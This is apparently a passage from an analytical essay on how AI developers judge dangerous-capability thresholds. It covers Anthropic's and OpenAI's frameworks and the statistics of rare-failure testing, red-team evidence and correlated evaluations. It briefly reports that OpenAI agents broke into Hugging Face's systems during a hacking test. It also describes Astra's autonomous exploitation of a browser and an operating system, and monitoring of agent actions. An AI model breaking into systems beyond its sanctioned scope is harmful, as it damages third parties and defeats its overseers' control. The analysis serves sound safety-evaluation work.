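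Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

Version 3.4 has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so a yearly growth factor of $b$ would have to become $b^2$. For example, a ninefold yearly gain in effective scale would have to become an 81-fold gain. The faster rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

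It must also be "plausible" that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that a continued trend would bring even greater acceleration. The rule has three standards of evidence (expected, plausible and likely), none of them quantified. "Plausible" makes the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic doesn't have to prove that AI caused the speed-up. But the threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that it is, which puts the burden back on showing danger.

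The difference mattered in 2026. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

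An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but it can't rule out a true factor above 2 unless it is extremely precise. With a hypothetical standard error of 0.2, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be about 44%, and Anthropic would have needed an estimate below about 1.67 to be 95% sure of being under the limit. The 2024 wording required a model to be sufficiently far from a threshold, and 1.97 would hardly have qualified.

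On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

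There is a good case for letting a forecast trigger a safety rule, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders find a forecast harder to check. Anthropic had METR leave out some of its forecasts for future models, on the grounds that confidential details could help other developers move faster. The filing doesn't say which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or how sure it is.

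### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 is the clearest example so far of this default in practice. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. If a model was Critical, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

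On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level in Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent for risky actions.

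OpenAI made other pauses that summer because its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that on 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

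OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The evidence behind that conclusion was strong but not uniform. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it had probably seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI's experts then had it attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours it produced a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that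 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Someone who wanted proof of danger could still dispute whether a browser, an operating system and Irregular's list qualify as "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under the rule-out default, OpenAI didn't have to settle that dispute before acting, and it began tightening its controls on Astra 25 days before it reached a conclusion. But a single confirmed alarm is not enough to estimate how often the default raises false ones, and Anthropic had not confirmed the danger when it acted on Opus 4.

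OpenAI was less prepared for what came next. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A default that triggers safeguards is of limited use until someone has decided what those safeguards are. It is also unclear whether development ever halted in the framework's sense, because OpenAI continued whatever work already met the new requirements while it was writing them.

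### How far below the threshold is far enough?

OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better prompts, tools or extra training might bring out abilities that a test missed. A lower bound can't by itself rule out a dangerous ability, so the developer also has to judge how much more ability someone else could draw out and leave a margin for it.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective computing power, so that its tests would give a warning well before further scaling took a model over the threshold. It dropped the figure in 2024, explaining that it couldn't make confident predictions about such a buffer with its techniques. In one area, its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer.

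Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also includes an early warning system. It lists "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds on tests, which are meant to flag a model that might reach one of those levels before the next round of testing. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before external launch to check that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level. The company itself decides what counts as "manageable", much as Anthropic decides what counts as a "strong argument".

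The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires more explanation but doesn't require a number either. Developers that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, usually based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must justify why staying within their criteria makes the risk acceptable, and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. They must also leave an "appropriate" safety margin that accounts for abilities that improve after testing, tests that don't show a model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people find ways around.

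These are the right sources of doubt, and listing them makes it harder for a company to overlook one. But two signatories could comply while using very different margins. Functional safety engineers have a rough convention: they credit a doubtful system with one SIL lower, which allows for a failure rate about ten times higher. As an example of a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The margin is then the rule-out default itself, and its size again depends on the unstated $\varepsilon$.

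OpenAI also builds caution into its scoring. The system card covers four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological threat. Astra correctly answered about 63% of the 60 multiple-choice questions on one test, below the 80% warning level. But it had refused many questions, and a refusal may hide an ability that a determined user could draw out. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. With that adjustment, Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests instead of two, and OpenAI "precautionarily" treated the model as High in biology.

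For the Critical level in biology, Astra scored below the warning level on all four tests, so OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. One test asked the model to predict how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell would package. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a warning level of 0.600. With that many variants, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.57. A confidence interval around the score doesn't cover the larger doubt, which is whether the warning level marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI calls the 0.600 level preliminary and based it on expert guidance. It says levels for the other three tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

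### A null result is not a bound

OpenAI notes that laboratory studies might eventually change its view of Astra's biological abilities. The largest published study of this kind shows how much evidence that would take. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models while attempting laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code.

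Four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks with AI and five of 76 (6.6%) without it, a difference the researchers found was not significant. These numbers are too small to prove that the models were harmless. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI help cutting success by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

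Hong and colleagues got a narrower estimate by pooling results across the tasks: AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the assessors' credence that AI help at least doubled the chance of success would be about 13%, and they could be 95% sure only that the factor was below about 2.4. Participants with AI also did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, the clearest case, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

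A developer that needed proof of danger before applying safeguards would not get it from this trial. But the trial also couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, that AI doubles the share of people who complete the core tasks, so a developer that had to rule that out would have to apply the safeguards. Anthropic chose a doubling as its warning level for written laboratory protocols, though that is a different and easier task. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, a trial would need about 360 people in each group, even if AI made no difference. By the time such a trial was finished, the models it tested would be out of date.

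### Confidence in a whole safety case

A rule-out decision usually depends on several claims at once. The testers have to have tested the right abilities, drawn them out properly, and set the limits in the right place. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* has a calculation for part of such an argument, the case that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. The part has seven components, and the conclusion holds only if all seven do. If they are independent and the assessors hold each with probability $c$, their confidence in the whole is $c^7$. To reach 95%, they need

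$$c = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993.$$

A second method adds up the doubts. If the total doubt may be no more than 5%, each of the seven components can have about 0.7%, which again means 99.3% confidence in each. This method also works when the components aren't independent, because the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

| Components that must all hold | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each is held at 95% |
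|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 99.3% | 70% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 36% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 8% |

The last two rows extend the same calculation to longer arguments, assuming independence. A complete safety case has many more than seven components, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.9% sure of a judgement such as "our testers drew out the model's full ability".

Separate arguments can also support the same conclusion without forming a chain. If two independent arguments each support it with 80% confidence, both fail only 4% of the time. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't design a working cyberattack, and also that the developer's monitoring would catch anyone who tried to use the model for one. As with the chemical plant's safeguards, though, a shared weakness such as a flawed test could defeat both arguments.

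The other option that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes is to make a weaker claim with more confidence. A developer could claim that the probability of harm above a certain number of dollars or deaths is no more than some percentage, rather than claim to have ruled out a dangerous ability. Anthropic's change from "rule out" to "strong argument" can be read as a move in that direction. But the weaker claim is only useful if it specifies how much risk remains. "Not significantly more likely" gives neither a bound on the risk nor a level of confidence.

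### Should developers have to give a number?

Critics argue that a standard without a number hardly binds anyone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, points out that the framework doesn't specify a level of assurance and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's safety advisers have to be "confident" that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. A company under pressure to release could lower its standard a little each time without breaking its own rule.

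Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

There are also good reasons to rely on judgement rather than fixed tests. When Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, it said that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise an alarm when the risk is still far below the dangerous level. It also said that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Astra's perfect score on a public hacking test supports the case for judgement. A rule based on that score alone would have counted Astra's memory of flaws as new skill, but OpenAI's experts noticed the problem and built a new test from recent flaws.

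A required number could also be falsely precise. If a regulator demanded 95% confidence, developers would probably report 95% even if the evidence didn't support such an exact figure. In the work on the seven-component calculation, credible probabilities for claims about AI were hard to assign, and a panel of language models was tried in place of human experts. A panel makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but it can give the same wrong answer every time.

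These objections are stronger against a number that decides the outcome than against one that developers only have to record. A company could keep its holistic judgement and still write down, before each release, its credence that the model has reached the threshold. Anyone could then ask why it released one model at 3% and another at 15%. Over enough models, outsiders could also check whether those given a 5% chance of having reached a threshold had done so about 5% of the time. This check might never be possible for catastrophic misuse, because nobody will run the experiment, but it is possible for faster AI research, where the progress shows up in the data within a year or two. Anthropic's forecast of November 2026 would have been a good first case.

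## How much testing rare failures require

All four views require evidence about how often a system fails, but they differ on how much of it testing can supply. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure, which might take an afternoon. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion uses takes about three billion. If running that many trials is impractical, no acceptance sampling plan is feasible, and an expected pfd depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand.

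### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers first faced this problem with systems such as flight computers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they took it up because some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour. Two papers from 1993 worked out what this requirement would mean for software.

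Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would fail about once in $10^{10}$ hours.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
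| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure also gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence takes even longer, about 3.4 million years of total running time.

Testers can instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that testers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

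*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging slows down like this. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In the paper's data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

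Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the majority decides. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together on only about 3 inputs in $10^{12}$. But someone has to show that they fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, joint failures happen once in $10^7$ hours, about a thousand times more often than they would if the versions failed independently, yet a century of testing would probably reveal none. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent versions would have had.

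Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of a further $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only about 1 in 1,000. An assessor would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of seeing another billion. Anyone who claims more than this must have held strong prior beliefs, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that those beliefs need a scientific basis.

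They didn't think the requirement was absurd. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, one failure in $10^9$ hours means roughly a 10% chance that such a failure ever happens. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that no computer has to be that reliable. UK nuclear guidelines, for example, never allowed a claimed pfd below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Civil aviation instead kept the strict target for the aircraft and judged the software by its development process. Butler and Finelli saw a choice between relaxing the requirement and giving up on measuring whether software meets it, and found neither appealing.

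Butler and Finelli's time estimates don't transfer directly to AI. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't easily run it faster than real time. They calculated that a system with only one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could meet the same requirement in about 1.3 years. Language models are closer to that case, since a developer can test thousands of copies at once. AI testing is limited more by the number of trials a developer can pay for and the difficulty of judging the answers than by time.

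### What 271 million driverless miles can show

The best-known calculation of this kind for an AI system is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock on how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

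Those figures assume a perfect record. If the cars' death rate were close to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to test the cars against the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety in terms of deaths by test-driving them before release.

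Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has since covered almost exactly the RAND distance. Its figures for its five service areas add up to 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The company counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury. It reports 55 fewer of these crashes, or 95% fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This implies about three crashes instead of 58, so at most about three were fatal.

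| Kind of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction: best estimate | Reduction supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 185 | about 1,026 | 82% | about 80% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | about 87% |
| Death | 0 to 3 | about 3 | unclear | none |

The first two rows use Waymo's own human benchmark as if it were exact. The last row is a rougher comparison because it uses the national death rate, which counts deaths instead of fatal crashes and includes every kind of road.

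The record on injuries is strong, and a smaller independent study supports this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, which is enough to put the rate below 1.6 per million miles at 95% confidence.

Even if no crash was fatal, the record can't show with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is below the human rate. The upper limit would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With three fatal crashes, it would be 2.86. The fleet had covered over 220 million miles by March, according to Quartz (2026), so it was adding about 50 million a quarter and probably passed 275 million in July. But if even one crash was fatal, the classical test requires 435 million miles.

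The reduction is larger for serious crashes than for injuries in general, and if that pattern extends to fatal crashes, Waymo's cars also cause far fewer deaths. This is plausible, since many fatal crashes are more violent versions of ordinary ones. But it is still an extrapolation, because a fault that causes no harm for 100 million miles and then kills several people would not show up in the injury figures beforehand.

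Waymo gathered most of this evidence by operating a taxi service, so the RAND conclusion about testing before release still holds. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message in which Strigini agrees with that conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

### How far a clean AI test can shift the odds

Tests of language models raise the same difficulty with smaller numbers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur asks how far a single result can shift an assessor's odds between two harm rates, and calls the largest possible shift the "evidential ceiling" of the test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at a rate $p$ or at a lower rate $rp$, where $r=0.5$ means half as often. If it gets through $n$ independent prompts without a harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

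$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

When $p$ = 1%, 299 prompts meet the usual 95% standard, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. But a model with a 0.5% rate would produce a clean result only 22% of the time, so that result divides the odds of the 1% rate against the 0.5% rate by about 4.5. An assessor who initially considered the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one an 18% chance. Dividing the odds by 10 takes 458 prompts, and dividing them by 100 takes 915.

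If $\tau$ is the factor by which the assessor wants to multiply the odds, the number of prompts needed is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p(1-r)}.$$

The same formula gives the lowest harm rate that a fixed budget can say anything useful about. With 100,000 prompts, $r=0.5$ and $\tau=0.5$, it is

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{0.693}{100{,}000\times0.5}\approx1.4\times10^{-5},$$

or about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, 100,000 clean answers can't even halve the odds. A model with a million uses a day could give about 14 harmful answers a day at that rate. If the assessor wants to divide the odds by 100, the limit is much higher, at about 1 in 11,000.

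The choice of $r$ makes little difference here, since comparing the model with a perfectly safe one would only halve the limit. The budget matters more. Bhardwaj estimates that an agent run costs $5 to $15, so 100,000 runs would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million. A leading developer could pay ten times that to investigate one catastrophic risk, which would lower the limit to about 1 in 720,000. It probably couldn't pay that much each time it changes the model.

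The limit also assumes that the prompts are independent, but benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases. If each family has ten prompts and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Kaur compared eight widely used test suites with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a harm rate of 1%, but XSTest has only 250. None has the 2,995 needed for a rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would give no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Testers need about 3,700 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and with the eight suites that chance ranges from 15% to 59%.

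This audit only shows whether a suite is long enough. Its harm rates are assumptions, and two of the eight suites don't try to draw out harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts check whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench, the longest suite at 2,100 questions, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The finding that most suites are adequate at 1% therefore overstates how well they test for harmful answers.

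Testers can avoid the limit with a method that separates safe models from dangerous ones more sharply than a fixed list of prompts does. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of skilled attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the attackers fail, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and $r=0.5$. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt depends on the last.

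To use such a result, testers have to know the 90% and the 10%. They can measure the 90% by attacking a reference model known to be dangerous, but developers almost never publish that figure. The campaign helps show whether a determined attacker can get dangerous help from the model, which suits the precautionary view, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

### Sampling where failures cluster

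If most failures come from a small part of the input range, testers can concentrate on that part and then correct their estimate for the uneven sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this method on school mathematics problems. The researchers turned nine problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, and tested three small language models.

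The failures were concentrated on particular inputs. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 86% of a Qwen model's failures were on problems that mentioned one cup of water, because the model made an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons.

Their method starts with random versions of a problem and records which names and numbers appear in the failures. It then draws those values more often and repeats the process for ten rounds. The final estimate uses importance sampling, which weights each failure by the probability of drawing that version under ordinary random sampling, divided by the probability of drawing it under this method. The weighting keeps the extra failures from inflating the estimated rate.

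The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Most savings were above 2, but some were close to 1, meaning almost no saving. The factor of 156 applies only when the model answers each question 16 times and the majority answer counts. With four answers, the saving on the same template was about 6%. Voting removes random errors and leaves the errors that the model makes every time, which are the ones that cluster. A product that gives each user a single answer would probably benefit much less.

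The method reduces the number of trials needed, but it assumes that the testers have found all the important clusters. Suppose failures happen only in 1% of the input range, and the model fails there 1% of the time, for an overall rate of 1 in 10,000. If testers run 9,000 of their 10,000 trials in that region, they see about 90 failures. Ordinary sampling would need about 900,000 trials to see as many.

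A second cluster elsewhere might cause another failure in every 10,000 ordinary uses. The testers' remaining 1,000 trials cover the whole range, as Kim and colleagues recommend, but they would have about a 90% chance of missing this cluster. If they missed it, the testers would report half the true failure rate with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

The method also reduces the testing needed only if the early rounds find some failures. Otherwise, it keeps sampling at random. Kim and colleagues' title refers to "five nines" (99.999%), but the failure rates they measured were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and they left out combinations of model and template whose failures were too rare to study. For those with no failures in a million trials, they could give only the ordinary upper limit on the failure rate, about 1 in 190,000 at their stricter confidence level. Importance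 sampling therefore seems most useful for measuring a known weakness precisely and least useful for a catastrophic failure that nobody has seen yet.

### Starting from other evidence

Testers may also need fewer trials if they already have good reason to think the system is safe. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied conservative Bayesian inference to the RAND problem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They imagined a developer aiming for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and asked how many miles an assessor would need to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as humans.

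An assessor who starts 90% confident that the developer has reached its goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND distance, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. The method needs fewer miles than the classical test only if the starting confidence is above about 49%. At 95% it needs none, because the assessor already has the required confidence.

One fatal crash changes the results. The right-hand column below shows what their formula and the usual classical one give for a record with a single death.

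| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test, 95% confidence | 275 million | 435 million |
| Bayesian, 90% confident at the start | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| Bayesian, 10% confident at the start | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

The increase is so large because the method uses the worst case consistent with the assessor's belief. "At least 100 times safer" includes cars that almost never have a fatal crash, down to a floor that Zhao and colleagues set at one death in $10^{15}$ miles. If the good cars are that safe, a death is strong evidence that the cars being tested are not the good ones. If the assessor believed that the good cars were exactly 100 times safer than humans, the 90% row would need about 500 million miles after one death. The floor barely affects the distance required when there have been no deaths, but after a single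 death it can triple that distance.

The whole saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They describe supporting strong enough beliefs as an unsolved problem.

A good track record helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an assessor with no other information should give the next attempt a chance of

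$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

To reach 90%, the developer would need eight previous successes, each a system already shown to be 100 times safer than human drivers, which is the kind of evidence that was missing in the first place.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also start with a small release and use evidence from each stage to support the next. The 2022 method of Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini works for stages of any length and requires about 92% starting confidence for a fivefold extension.

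Suppose an assessor gives a credence of $\theta$ to the design having no dangerous faults, and assumes nothing about how bad it is otherwise. After a period of safe operation, the chance of getting safely through a further period $k$ times as long is at least the smallest value of

$$\frac{\theta+(1-\theta)x^{1+k}}{\theta+(1-\theta)x},$$

where $x$, between 0 and 1, is the chance that a faulty system would have survived so far. To be 95% sure of no accident in the next stage, the assessor needs the following starting confidence.

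| Length of the next stage | Starting confidence needed in a faultless design |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the operation so far | 29% |
| Equal to the operation so far | 82% |
| Five times the operation so far | 92% |
| Ten times the operation so far | 93% |

Expanding in small stages therefore requires much less confidence. An assessor who is 29% confident could never justify a fivefold expansion by this standard, but could justify expanding by a tenth and then reviewing the results. Like the other two methods, this one depends on an assumption, here that the design might really have no dangerous faults. It also requires that the operators notice accidents, and that the system and its use stay much the same from one stage to the next.

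However, small stages don't reduce the total risk of an accident. If an assessor starts 29% confident and keeps approving stages that each add a tenth to the total operation so far, the total will double during the eighth stage. Over that period, the chance of at least one accident could be as high as 30%, the same as if the developer had planned the doubling in one step. Going slowly does let the developer stop after the first accident, before the same fault causes many more.

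This works reasonably well for cars. If driverless cars are no safer than people, the 275 million miles of the RAND test would lead to about three deaths, roughly as many as human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Waymo has also grown slowly compared with its record, since the 50 million miles it added between March and June were less than a quarter of what it had already driven.

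Zero-failure testing works badly when even one failure is intolerable. For 95% confidence, the test must run long enough that a system failing exactly at the maximum acceptable rate would fail about three times on average, however serious the failures are. To show from safe operation alone that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack less than once a century, a developer would need about 300 years of operation without the model contributing to one.

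## Whether test results hold in deployment

A developer whose model completes 2,995 trials without a failure can report 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. That figure covers only sampling error, and it applies to deployment only under four conditions:

- The deployed system is the one that the testers examined.
- Users' inputs come in the same mix as the test inputs.
- The trials are independent, so one result doesn't change the odds of the next.
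- The testers recognise every failure.

If one of these conditions doesn't hold, running more tests of the same kind usually won't fix the problem.

### Trials that succeed or fail together

Prompts that share a template or a topic tend to fail together, so each extra one adds less information than an unrelated prompt would. The correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each group has $m$ prompts, the design effect is

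$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would measure the failure rate equally precisely. Here is the result for 1,000 prompts in 50 groups of 20.

| Correlation within a group | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | Upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
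| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 0.55% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 5.8% |

The design effect is only a rough guide when there are no failures, so the last column uses a separate calculation based on the beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends this model when grouping matters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a similar correction to the standard error for benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage.

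Testers have to measure $\rho$ because it varies a lot. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied seven collections of records of many AI agents attempting the same tasks. In six of them, $\rho$ was between 0.25 and 0.81. In one collection, 520 runs on 13 command-line tasks carried about as much information as 30 independent runs.

Gan and colleagues also checked a standard method for deciding how many runs an AI judge can grade without a human. The method assumes the runs are independent and allows a 5% chance that the judge's error rate exceeds a set limit. On one collection, it let the judge grade 98% of the runs, but when they resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the resamples. They couldn't make the method fail in simulations, so the evidence against it comes mainly from that collection. The alternatives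 with strict guarantees for grouped data didn't let the judge grade any runs on any of the seven collections.

Failures can also come in bursts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters, the pfd $x$ and the chance $\lambda$ that one failure is followed by another. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is

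$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda=x$, the trials are independent and the chance of completing $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-x)^n$. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 then has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the same system has a 74% chance, and the tester would need about 30,000 trials to bring it down to 5%. If $\lambda$ is 1, the chance is 99.9% however long the test runs.

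Salako and Zhao's method lets the assessor be unsure whether test results are independent. The assessor states how likely correlation is, and the method finds the lowest confidence consistent with that belief. In their example, the bound is 1 in 10,000 and the assessor sees a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would under independence. It then peaks and falls towards zero, because a very long clean record starts to look more like the product of correlated tests than of a good system.

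The fall to zero depends partly on the prior, which assigns zero probability to the software having no faults. Salako and Zhao report that allowing for this possibility seems to bring the two confidence levels much closer together. Either way, they advise an assessor who sees a surprisingly long record without failures to check whether the tests are too easy or the testers are missing failures.

### Release gates with correlated tests

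Many developers release a model only if it passes a whole set of tests. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, analyses release rules that require a model to pass at least $r$ of $k$ tests. The target is that 99% of released models are good enough, which is a probability about released models, not a classical confidence level. The main example assumes 100 bad candidates for every good one, a 30% chance that a bad model passes any given test, and a 5% chance that a good model fails it.

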